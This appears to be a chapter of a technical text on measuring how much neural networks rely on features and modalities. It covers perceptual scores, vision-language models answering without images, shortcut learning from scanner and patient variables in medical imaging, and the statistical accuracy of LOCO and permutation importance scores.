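The choice of normalisation can greatly change the score. LXMERT, a vision-language network, correctly answered 85.30% of the yes-or-no questions in the VQAv2 dataset. With shuffled images, it answered 64.58% correctly, a fall of 20.72 percentage points. Always giving the most common answer would be correct 49.49% of the time. The score for the images is therefore 41% with the first normalisation and 24% with the second.

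Gat and colleagues used the score to examine VQA-CP, a version of the data in which the common answers differ between training and testing. CSS, the most accurate model they tested on it, answered 83.11% of the yes-or-no questions correctly with the right images and 82.52% with shuffled ones. Its training included artificial examples that changed how often each answer was correct. When Gat and colleagues trained an older model with the new answers but the original images and questions, its overall accuracy rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, close to CSS's 57.89%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the changed answer frequencies.

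In SocialIQ, a model watches a video of a social situation and judges whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. One model was 67.38% accurate. Shuffling the videos lowered its accuracy by 2.96 percentage points, shuffling the questions by 2.19, and shuffling the proposed answers by 10.27. A model trained on the proposed answers alone reached 68.65%, higher than the full model. Correct answers tended to sound positive and wrong ones negative. A standard sentiment classifier with no training on the task reached 66.7%, while always choosing the more common label would give 57.14%.

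### Three scores for the same network

A modality's score can depend on how a researcher removes it, even if the network and the test data stay the same. Suppose a network classifies photographs by whether they show a dog, 70% of them do, and the network is always right.

| How the researcher removes the photograph | Accuracy without it | Score in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Swap it for a random one | 58% | 42 |
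| Replace it with a grey rectangle | 30% | 70 |
| Retrain the network without photographs | 70% | 30 |

After a swap, the network answers correctly for the wrong photograph. Its answer is still right if both photographs show a dog (probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or if neither does (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so it is right 58% of the time. If a grey rectangle replaces the photograph, the network always answers "no" because the rectangle shows no dog, and it is right only 30% of the time. A network retrained without photographs learns to answer "yes" every time and is right 70% of the time.

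The score of 30 is the predictive power of the photographs. Swapping gives a higher score because the network receives wrong information instead of none. The grey rectangle's score depends on how the network responds to an empty image. If only 30% of the photographs showed a dog, that score would fall from 70 to 30, and the other two would stay the same.

*SHAPE* (2022) objects that the perceptual score mixes swaps between examples with the same correct answer and swaps between examples with different correct answers. In the dog example, accuracy stays at 100% after the first kind of swap and falls to zero after the second, so the score of 42 is the percentage of swaps that are of the second kind. *SHAPE* argues that the two kinds can have opposite effects that cancel out in the average, and proposes a more detailed version of the score.

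Real models show similar effects. On VQAv2 questions about numbers, LXMERT answered 14.55% correctly with shuffled images, less than the 19.01% from always giving the most common answer. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the vision-language model LLaVA answered 94% of 300 yes-or-no questions correctly with the images. Without them, it never answered "yes", which was the correct answer to half the questions, so its accuracy was 50%. Blacking out part of each image lowered the accuracy only to 88%, and blacking out more lowered it to 78%.

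### Knocking feature blocks in and out

Some networks process each group of features, or block, in a separate branch before combining them. A medical network might have one branch for genetic data, one for scans and one for the patient's history. *Ranking Feature-Block Importance in Artificial Multiblock Neural Networks* (Jenul, Schrunner and colleagues, 2021) removes blocks inside the network. Knocking a block out means replacing the outputs of its branch with their averages over the training data. Knocking it in means keeping its branch's outputs and replacing those of all the other branches with their averages. These operations resemble leaving a feature out and using it alone, but need no retraining.

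Jenul and colleagues then compare the altered predictions with the network's normal ones. They sort both into ℓ equally wide bins and calculate the mutual information between them, written MI:

$$\text{knock-in} = \frac{\text{MI}}{\log_2 \ell} \qquad \text{knock-out} = 1 - \frac{\text{MI}}{\log_2 \ell}$$

A block has a high knock-in score if it can reproduce most of the network's output by itself, and a high knock-out score if the output changes greatly without it. In a simulation with eight blocks of 32 features, both scores recovered the intended ranking when the blocks differed only in the strength of their effects.

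Neither formula uses the correct answers, so these scores measure agreement with the network's own output, not accuracy. The size of the scores is also hard to interpret. With eight bins, log₂ ℓ is 3 bits. If the network's outputs are unevenly spread and contain only 2 bits of information, a block with no effect still gets a knock-out score of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A block whose removal halved every output would get the same score, because the halved outputs would still determine the original ones. To measure a contribution to accuracy, an analyst could use the same replacements but compare the loss with and without the block.

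### Answering visual questions without the image

Vision-language models often do well on tests of visual understanding even without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave leading models multiple-choice questions from MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy), with and without the images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where chance is the percentage expected from random guessing.

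| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 20 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 20 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 20 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 20 |

The result for MMMU-Pro is striking because its creators had tried to remove questions that models could answer from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues state that, in every case they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that the images added. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. Its accuracy without images was 32.1% on MicroVQA and 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM, and the images added 36.7 and 39.9 percentage points respectively.

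They summarise each result as the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, this ratio is 63%, but both accuracies include lucky guesses. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from each, as Burgert and colleagues do when they compare datasets, lowers the ratio to 45%. The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions. If a model is right 80% of the time with images and guesses at random without them, its ratio is 63% before the correction and zero after it.

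Even the chance level can be misleading. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a five-option test with a fixed layout, on which one model scored 100% without images by always choosing the third option. Random guessing would score 20%, but a constant answer can score 100%, so the images have no predictive power in that test.

A model that scores high without images may still use them when it has them. The text and the image may contain the same information, like X1 and X2 in the running example. Other tests depend almost entirely on the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), openly available models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image but only 5–9% without it.

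### Knowledge, patterns and lucky guesses

A model may answer without the image because it knows the subject or because the questions contain patterns. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) separates these explanations by training a language model on the text of a test's own questions. Training raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, so they contain many learnable patterns. Training made little difference on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, but GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without seeing the images, which suggests that it used general knowledge.

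Testing a model without training it first can miss such patterns. The same untrained model scored close to the 25% chance level on the multiple-choice questions in both VSI-Bench and MMStar, a benchmark designed to require images. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

Asadi and colleagues found a more extreme case in ReXVQA, a collection of questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small language model on the questions and answers without any images. On new questions, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models they tested, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. This comparison measures how well a model can learn to answer from the wording of the questions, but not how much the other models relied on that wording.

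Researchers have responded by filtering out questions that models can answer from the text alone. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran five models eight times on each of 23,250 questions from 18 tests, without the images. They removed yes-or-no questions with an average accuracy above 80% and other questions above 50%, which eliminated 40.7% of the collection.

Asadi and colleagues used a stricter rule, removing every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image. This removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, but luck could explain much of that. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions. The rule can also keep questions whose wording leads models to a wrong answer. That may be why GPT-5.1, when given the images, scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20%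 expected by chance.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

Testers can omit an image without comment, replace it with a blank one or tell the model that it is missing. *HumanVQA* (2026) used a plain grey picture for the eight models that cannot run without an image and gave the others only text. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 94% with the images and from 49% to 60% without them, but the dog example shows that a grey picture and no picture can have different effects.

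The instructions also affect accuracy when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues removed the image and either said nothing about it to GPT-5.1 or told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy was lower with the warning on all three tests. Without the warning, models often described the missing image in detail, as if they could see it. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the warning makes models more conservative, so that they use fewer of the hidden patterns in the questions. They call this an inference because they did not examine the models' internal workings.

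A small change in a prompt's wording can even move a score from below chance to well above it. VideoMME's creators reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered fewer than 15% of the test's four-option questions about videos correctly without the video. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) measured 41.4% for the same model and test. The scores probably differ because models that refuse to answer under one prompt will answer under a slightly different one. Because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, the first result makes the video appear to contribute over 26 percentage points more than the second does.

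## Checking whether a recorded variable accounts for a network's accuracy

An analyst can't remove a patient's age from an X-ray the way they can remove colour from a photograph, because age changes bones, joints and lungs throughout the image. Each scanner also adds its own pattern of noise and sharpness. But hospitals record these variables in the file header or the patient's notes. An analyst who suspects that a network relies on one of them can use the recorded values to choose test cases instead of altering the images.

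### AUC

Studies of this kind usually measure accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random positive case, such as a patient with a fracture, a higher score than a random negative one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike the share of correct answers, AUC does not depend on how common the condition is, so it stays comparable when the analyst changes the proportion of positive cases in the test set.

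### Matching, stratification and baselines

Matching selects test cases so that the recorded variable no longer predicts the label:

1. Note the variable's value for each positive case in the test set.
2. Pair each positive case with an unused negative case that has the same value, or the closest one available.
3. Discard the remaining negative cases.
4. Run the unchanged network on the matched cases and compare its AUC with the AUC on a random sample of similar size.

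Stratification divides the test set into groups that share a value of the recorded variable, such as all images from one scanner. The analyst then computes the AUC within each group, where the variable is constant and so cannot help the network distinguish the classes.

To build a recorded-variable baseline, the analyst trains a simple model to predict the label from the recorded variable alone, then tests it on the same cases as the network. The simple model's AUC indicates how much accuracy the variable could provide.

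Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with a fracture and 900 without. Scanner A took the X-rays of 80 patients with a fracture and 180 without, and scanner B took the rest. One network gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low score. A randomly chosen patient with a fracture scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without one if the first was scanned on A and the second on B, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two tie if they were scanned on the same scanner, which has a probability of 0.32. The AUC counts a tie as half, so it is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

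Matching keeps 80 fracture-free patients from A and 20 from B. The probability of a win falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and that of a tie rises to 0.68, so the AUC is 0.50. The table also includes two other networks. The first ignores the scanner and finds a crack in 60% of fractures, without false alarms. The second ranks all images from A above those from B, but uses cracks to order the images from each scanner.

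| Network | All 1,000 cases | 200 matched cases | Within each scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises only the scanner | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recognises only cracks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ranks by scanner, then by cracks | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

A baseline given only the scanner scores 0.80 on the full test set, the same as the first two networks, so this comparison doesn't show which of them relies on the scanner. A baseline that scores lower than a network is more conclusive evidence that the network uses other information, because a network that used only the recorded variable could not do better than the best model based on it.

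Matching can also underestimate what a network detects. The network in the last row has an AUC of 0.80 within each scanner but only 0.70 on the matched set, where its higher scores for scanner A favor the negative case in as many pairs as the positive case. If the analyst matches on many variables, few positive-negative pairs agree on all of them, and the AUC can approach 0.5 even if the network ranks similar patients well. Comparing each positive case only with its own matched partner avoids this problem.

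### Hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used matching to examine a network trained on hip X-rays from a New York health system. Their data included five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital-process variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the X-ray was ordered as a priority. Networks could predict all of these variables from the X-ray, and identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00.

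For each X-ray with a fracture, the researchers calculated how much every fracture-free X-ray differed from it on the chosen variables, then picked the most similar one they had not already picked. They used only hospital-process variables known when the image was taken.

| Test set | X-rays | Mean age | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 5,970 | 61 | 0.78 |
| Random fracture-free X-rays | 416 | 67 | 0.77 |
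| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 75 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 75 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital-process variables | 411 | 74 | 0.52 |

The last result had a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network did no better than chance. A baseline model given only the hospital-process variables reached 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the network that read the X-rays, and adding image features to the baseline did not improve it. Badgeley and colleagues concluded that the recorded variables were the main source of the network's predictions.

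The evidence supports that conclusion, but it does not prove that the network detected no fractures. The researchers calculated one AUC for each matched set, so they could have missed some ability to rank similar patients. The network was also weak. It received X-rays shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, its final classifier used only ten summary numbers per image, and just 572 of its training images showed a fracture.

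Gale and colleagues in Australia developed another hip-fracture network, which had an AUC of 0.99 both before and after matching. It first located the hip joint and then processed it at a much higher resolution. Fewer recorded variables were available for matching, but the result shows that hip-fracture networks do not have to depend on those variables.

Such dependence matters most when a doctor combines the network's score with other information. A doctor who knows that the patient is old and has fallen may count those facts twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by treating the network's score and the patient variables as independent evidence. The resulting AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

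### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, investigated how their networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The networks usually reached an AUC above 0.95, although radiologists generally consider the task impossible. The researchers tested possible explanations one at a time. For some, they trained a simple model on the recorded variable, and for others they tested the image network with the variable held roughly constant or its visible signs removed.

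| Possible explanation | Simple model without the image | Image network with the explanation controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 | 0.92–0.99 within body-mass groups |
| Disease | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 on X-rays with no finding |
| Bone density | – | 0.94–0.96 with the brightest areas clipped |
| Breast density | 0.54 | – |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | – |
| Age, sex, disease and body mass together | 0.64–0.65 | – |

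For comparison with the breast-density models, the network that read mammograms had an AUC of 0.81. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes two ways of stratifying by body mass. On one dataset, the researchers trained and tested networks separately within four body-mass groups. On another, they divided an existing network's test results by body-mass group.

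None of these variables, alone or combined, came close to explaining the networks' accuracy, but the figures do not measure how much each one contributed. A network could use everything that body mass reveals about race and still score above 0.9 within each group because it has other clues. A recorded variable may also be cruder than the image. Body mass index is one number, whereas an X-ray shows how fat and muscle are distributed.

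Two of the tests are less conclusive. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that clipping the brightest pixels may not remove all signs of bone density. They also report an AUC of only 0.75 for a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases. Balancing the diseases may have left fewer training images, so the lower AUC does not by itself show that disease explains the original accuracy, but disease may explain more of it than the low baseline suggests.

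*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound videos than other networks had from X-rays, and that the ultrasound networks did not generalize well to other institutions. Its experiments suggest that these networks relied on known differences between the patient groups.

### Scanners and image-acquisition settings

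The simple models in the 2022 study used facts about the patients, but the way staff take an X-ray can also differ between groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter as evidence that recording settings, such as view position, contribute strongly to race recognition. In their own experiment, they trained a network to detect disease using only frontal X-rays, then tested how well a new final layer could predict race from the network's internal signals. The AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.86 in a similar test by Banerjee and colleagues on the same collection of X-rays. View position may explain part of the difference, but Sutariya and Petersen also balanced the test set by race and disease and varied the training images at random.

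Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, directly controlled the link between scanner and disease. Their scanners map blood in tissue with laser pulses and ultrasound. Even after the researchers corrected the visible artefacts, a network could tell devices of the same model apart with an AUC of 1.0. They then trained one network on data in which artery disease was more common in scans from one device, and another on data with no such link.

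The network trained on linked data did well when the test set had the same link or a stronger one, but its AUC fell steadily as the researchers weakened the link and then reversed it. The other network's AUC stayed stable. Because the researchers had created the link, they could confirm that changing the test set exposes a shortcut.

Reversing the link between the label and the recorded variable is a stricter test than matching. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reverses it by selecting a test set in which 95% of the cases have combinations of the two that were rare in training. In the fracture example, if scanner A took 20% of the X-rays with fractures and 80% of the others, the AUC of the network that recognises only the scanner would fall to 0.20.

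Baselines can reveal a problem before anyone trains a network. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, examined public mammography datasets and set an AUC of 0.60 as the threshold for stopping to investigate. In one dataset, a simple model given only the images' width, height, total pixels and aspect ratio separated suspicious mammograms from normal ones with an average AUC of 0.979, even though image width cannot reflect the breast tissue itself. Resizing every image to the same dimensions did not solve the problem, because four overall measures of sharpness and contrast still gave 0.847, although contrast may partly reflect the tissue.

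### Readable does not mean used

A network may encode a variable without using it to make a diagnosis. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured encoding and use separately in six large pretrained networks. To measure encoding, they tested how well a simple classifier could predict each patient characteristic from a network's internal representation of an X-ray. To measure use, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear model could predict from the characteristic, retrained the diagnostic classifier, and recorded how much its AUC fell.

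| Characteristic | AUC for reading it | Average fall in diagnostic AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The characteristics that mattered most were those most strongly associated with the diagnoses. How easily a classifier could predict a characteristic was a much poorer indicator of its importance. The subtraction was incomplete, because a more flexible classifier could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. Retraining could also have compensated for the loss, as in any ablation study with redundant features. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) checks whether the weights for a diagnosis resemble those for a recorded variable, without removing anything.

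Even a clear fall in AUC does not show that a network uses the variable itself. Subtracting heart failure also removes whatever varies with it, such as an enlarged heart, a problem Kim and colleagues describe in general terms. Matching has the same limitation. When Badgeley and colleagues added symptoms to the variables they matched on, they also happened to equalise the odds of a fracture on the two most common scanners. The fall from 0.76 to 0.67 could be due to symptoms, scanners or both.

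### Variables that nobody tested

Even if a dataset passes every planned check, another recorded variable may still predict the label. Toufah and colleagues restricted a Chinese mammography collection to one part, where image dimensions gave an AUC of 0.50 and texture 0.58. They then tried the serial number in the patient identifier, which predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.9926. The number is not visible in the image, so a network could use this association only if something visible, such as the effect of a change in equipment or processing, varied with the number.

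The accuracy that remains after matching may also come from unrecorded variables. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues combined all three procedures in a study of voice recordings, *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022). The network detected infection with an AUC of 0.846 before matching and 0.619 after matching on age, gender and reported symptoms. The AUC within matched groups was also about 0.62. In a test set designed to resemble the general population, a model given symptoms and demographic data had an AUC of 0.757, and the audio network had 0.733.

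Coppock and colleagues attribute part of the remaining 0.62 to unmeasured differences, possibly in the recording environment or unreported symptoms. Matching can also remove a genuine sign of disease, because COVID-19 causes coughing. They accepted this because people can report a cough in a questionnaire more easily than a network can detect one in a recording. Their matched AUC therefore measures only what the recording adds to the questionnaire's information about infection.

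### The cases that remain after matching

Matching discards most of the negative cases when the disease is rare. In the hip-fracture study, the fully matched test set had 186 patients instead of 2,256, and X-rays from six scanners instead of 11. Fractures appeared in 50% of the images instead of 3%, and recent falls in 40% instead of 19%. The network's AUC of 0.52 on these cases does not predict its performance on the hospital's usual patients, for whom the scanner and the order's priority would still be informative. Its AUC was 0.77 on an equally small random sample, which helps separate the effect of matching from that of sample size.

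Matching also leaves a smaller sample, which makes the estimates less precise. *Correspondence Is Not Transfer* (2026) uses a standard test set of 11,119 people and a matched one of 1,814. Stratification keeps all the cases but may leave very few in some groups. When *Quantifying diffuse airspace disease on portable chest radiographs in acute respiratory failure* divided X-rays by image quality, a severity score had an AUC of 0.79 on the 20 poor-quality images, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 1.00.

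Neither procedure works if the positive and negative cases share no values of the recorded variable. In the mammography dataset that Toufah and colleagues could classify by image size, no suspicious image had the same dimensions as a normal one, so the images could not be matched by size.

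## How accurate the scores are, and how they vary between equally good networks

Suppose an analyst estimates a permutation score of 2.1 for X3 in model A of the running example, where the exact score is 2. A reported score can differ from a feature's true contribution for four reasons:

- The test set is finite, and another set of cases would give a different average loss.
- The algorithm uses random numbers, such as the shuffles in permutation importance or the feature orders in SAGE.
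- Training is imperfect, so the network predicts less well than the best possible model.
- Several networks can be equally accurate but rely on different features, and the analyst happened to train one of them.

For an analyst who studies one fixed network, only the test set and the random numbers matter.

### What repeated runs reveal

If the features and noise in the running example are normally distributed, the score of X3 has a standard error of about 0.14 with 1,000 test cases and one shuffle. Unlimited shuffling lowers this only to about 0.11, because every shuffle uses the same 1,000 cases. Estimating the standard error from the variation between 100 shuffles gives 0.009, less than a tenth of the real one.

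| What the analyst repeats | Errors that the variation reveals | Errors that it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles or feature orders | Random sampling in the algorithm | Test set, training, choice of network |
| Evaluation on resampled test cases | Test set | Training, choice of network |
| Training with new starting weights | Differences between networks trained on the same data | Test set, errors common to all the networks |
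| The whole procedure on resampled data | Test set, training data, starting weights, random sampling | Errors common to all the networks |

Repeating the runs does not reveal an error that they all share. For example, if all networks trained on 500 cases make too little use of a feature, their scores may be close to each other but too low.

Repeating the whole procedure also produces results that are not independent, because the repetitions reuse many of the same cases. Burk and colleagues offer a t-test with Nadeau and Bengio's correction for this dependence. For 25 random splits that each use 90% of the cases for training, the ordinary formula multiplies the variance between splits by 1/25. The correction multiplies it by 1/25 + 1/9, which makes the confidence interval almost twice as wide. Burk and colleagues note that earlier researchers recommended this test for permutation importance,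 but that nobody had specifically examined it for LOCO.

### Confidence intervals for LOCO

A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For LOCO, the rise in risk when a model is retrained without a feature, Williamson and colleagues use the interval

$$\hat{\psi} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat{\tau}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\hat{\psi}$ is the estimated score and n is the number of cases. Under squared error, $\hat{\tau}$ is the standard deviation across cases of the change in loss when the feature is left out. For X3 and ideal models, this standard deviation is √6 (about 2.45), so 1,000 cases give an interval of about 1 ± 0.15.

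The formula has no term for imperfect training. Williamson and colleagues justify this by noting that the best model minimises the risk, so a small departure from it raises the risk only in proportion to the square of that departure. They require the typical distance between the trained and best models' predictions to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so that its square shrinks faster than the sampling error, which shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 cases, for example, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and its square, $n^{-1/2}$, is 0.01.

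They also recommend cross-fitting, which keeps the evaluation cases separate from the training cases without wasting data. The analyst splits the data into several parts, trains on all but one, evaluates on the part left out, repeats this for each part, and averages the results. In simulations with up to 4,000 cases, intervals from random forests contained the true value too rarely without cross-fitting, but with it their coverage approached 95% as the sample grew.

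### Testing whether a feature adds anything

The interval is invalid for a feature that adds no predictive information. The best models with and without that feature make identical predictions, so the estimated score and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio may not follow a normal distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that conditional importance has the same problem, so a standard t-test is invalid for either measure.

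Williamson and colleagues solve this by estimating the risks of the full and reduced models on separate cases. The noise in the two estimates then no longer cancels, so the standard error stays above zero, but the result is less precise. For X3, splitting 1,000 test cases in half raises the standard error from 0.077 to 0.141. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call the resulting loss of power to detect relevant features substantial.

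In a large enough sample, even a trivial contribution differs significantly from zero, so Williamson and colleagues also provide a test of whether the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A hospital manager could use it to check whether a blood test adds more than one percentage point of accuracy. At the usual 5% level, testing 100 irrelevant features would produce five false positives on average, so Burk and colleagues advise correcting for the number of tests.

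### When training error dominates

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue that large networks are unlikely to learn as fast as these intervals require. They cite theoretical work in which the error of such networks typically shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ for n cases and d features. With 20 features and 10,000 cases, this expression is about 0.66, compared with the 0.1 required, ignoring constant factors. Simpler structure in the data could speed up learning, but Paillard and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. Their argument concerns general rates, so a particular network could still learn an easy target much faster.

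They derive the LOCO error without assuming a learning rate. They require only that the network's loss approaches the best possible loss as the data grow, and that the best model's loss has a finite variance. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the excess risk of the full network, meaning the gap between its risk and that of the best model f*. Let $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ be the same gap for the network trained without feature j. The risks estimated on a test set are then

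$$\hat{R}(\hat{f}) = R(f^*) + \mathcal{E} + O_P(n^{-1/2})$$

$$\hat{R}(\hat{f}_{-j}) = R(f^*_{-j}) + \mathcal{E}_{-j} + O_P(n^{-1/2})$$

The last term in each line is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the estimated LOCO score, and subtracting the true score leaves

$$\widehat{\text{LOCO}}_j - \text{LOCO}_j = \mathcal{E}_{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O_P(n^{-1/2})$$

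Training errors therefore cancel only if the two networks have the same excess risk. Suppose the full network in the running example computes 2·X1 + 1.5·X3, and the reduced network correctly computes 2·X1. The full network has an excess risk of 0.25, so the score of X3 tends to 0.75 instead of 1. With a million test cases, the interval would be very narrow and exclude the true value.

Paillard and colleagues find the same kind of error in SAGE, which averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. The error is a weighted average of differences in excess risk over all sets of features.

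### Scoring an ensemble instead of its members

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. Scoring the ensemble itself and averaging its members' scores can give different results. Suppose one network computes 2·X1 + 1.5·X3 and another computes 2·X1 + 0.5·X3. Each gives X3 a LOCO score of 0.75, so the average score is also 0.75. The ensemble computes 2·X1 + X3 and gives the correct score of 1. The coefficient on X3 is too large in one network and too small in the other, so averaging the predictions cancels their errors, but averaging the scores can't cancel their excess risks because excess risk is never negative.

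Under squared error, excess risk is the sum of a squared bias, which reflects errors common to all training runs, and a variance, which reflects differences between runs. Averaging B networks whose outputs have a correlation of ρ leaves the bias unchanged and multiplies the variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/B. Paillard and colleagues conclude that, apart from sampling error,

$$\text{error of the ensemble's score} = \left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\right) \times \text{error of the average score}$$

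For ten networks with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55. A hundred networks lower it only to 0.505, so making the networks more diverse helps more than adding similar ones. The derivation cancels the squared biases of the full and reduced networks, which is correct only if those biases are equal in size. If the full network consistently misses an interaction that doesn't matter for the reduced one, averaging over the ensemble doesn't remove the resulting error.

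### Why conditional and permutation importance gain less

Conditional and permutation importance use the same network before and after altering a feature. In the two-network example, the conditional scores of X3 are 3 and 1, which average to the correct score of 2. The ensemble's score is also 2, so it has no advantage over averaging the two networks' scores.

Let e be the difference between the network's prediction and the best one, and let X′ be the case with a redrawn feature. Redrawn cases have the same distribution as real ones, so the average of e² is the same in both losses and cancels. The remaining error is

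$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^*(X) - f^*(X'))\,e(X')\bigr]$$

This expression is proportional to e, so averaging it over the members gives the same result as calculating it for the ensemble. Paillard and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary shuffling by assuming that real cases can have any combination of feature values. In their simulations, ensembles predicted much better than their members, but the ensembles' permutation scores were barely more accurate than the members' scores.

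A smaller gain from ensembling does not mean the original score was more accurate. For the network that computes 2·X1 + 1.5·X3, the conditional score is 50% too high, while the LOCO score is 25% too low.

### Simulations and the UK Biobank

Paillard and colleagues tested ensembles on three simulated datasets with nonlinear targets, each with 20 features and as much noise as signal. They trained small neural networks and random forests, and estimated the true scores from 100,000 cases. Over 100 repetitions, the ensemble's LOCO and SAGE scores were consistently closer to the true values than the average of its members' scores, and they usually separated relevant features from irrelevant ones better. Averaging sometimes reduced the variance more but left a larger bias. The ensemble also outperformed averaging with 100 features.

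A test on breast cancer data used 50 genes from 572 patients, including ten genes that earlier research had linked to cancer subtypes. The researchers shuffled the values of the other 40 among the patients to make those genes irrelevant. Scoring the ensemble placed more of the ten known genes near the top of the ranking.

The UK Biobank study predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people. It selected the 50 proteins with the strongest individual linear associations, out of 2,922, and trained ten models on resampled data. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for its members. Scoring the ensemble and averaging its members' scores both identified known markers of obesity such as leptin. The ensemble also gave clearly positive LOCO scores to two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors, while the error bars on their averaged scores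 largely overlapped zero.

The study shows that the choice of approach matters in practice, but not which scores are more accurate, because the true scores are unknown. The ten models were boosted trees, not neural networks. Their learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 1, so some of the models may have been poor, which would have increased the ensemble's advantage.

### Equally accurate models that use different features

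An ensemble produces a single score, which can hide differences between its members' scores. In the running example, X2 is an exact copy of X1, so every model of the form a·X1 + (2 − a)·X2 + X3 makes the same predictions on real cases. Shuffling X1 adds a·(X1 − X1′) to the error, where X1′ is the shuffled value, so the permutation score of X1 is 2a². As a goes from 0 to 2, the score rises from 0 to 8. Averaging the predictions of the two extreme models gives the model with a = 1, which has a score of 2, while the average of the two models' scores is 4. All three models are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the ensemble's score.

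Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. To measure it, Fisher and colleagues define a Rashomon set, which contains every model in a chosen class whose risk is at most ε above that of a reference model. Model class reliance is the range of a feature's importance over this set:

$$\left[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} MR(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} MR(f)\right]$$

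MR is the ratio of the loss after shuffling to the original loss. In the example, the original loss is 1, so the ratio for X1 is 1 + 2a² and ranges from 1 to 9. The range depends on the class of models. If the class allows negative weights, it includes 3·X1 − X2 + X3, and the ratio reaches 19.

Scores also vary for features without copies. If the tolerance ε is 0.01, or 1% of the best possible squared error, the weight of X3 can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. Its permutation score can then be anything from 1.8 to 2.2, a variation of 10% in either direction.

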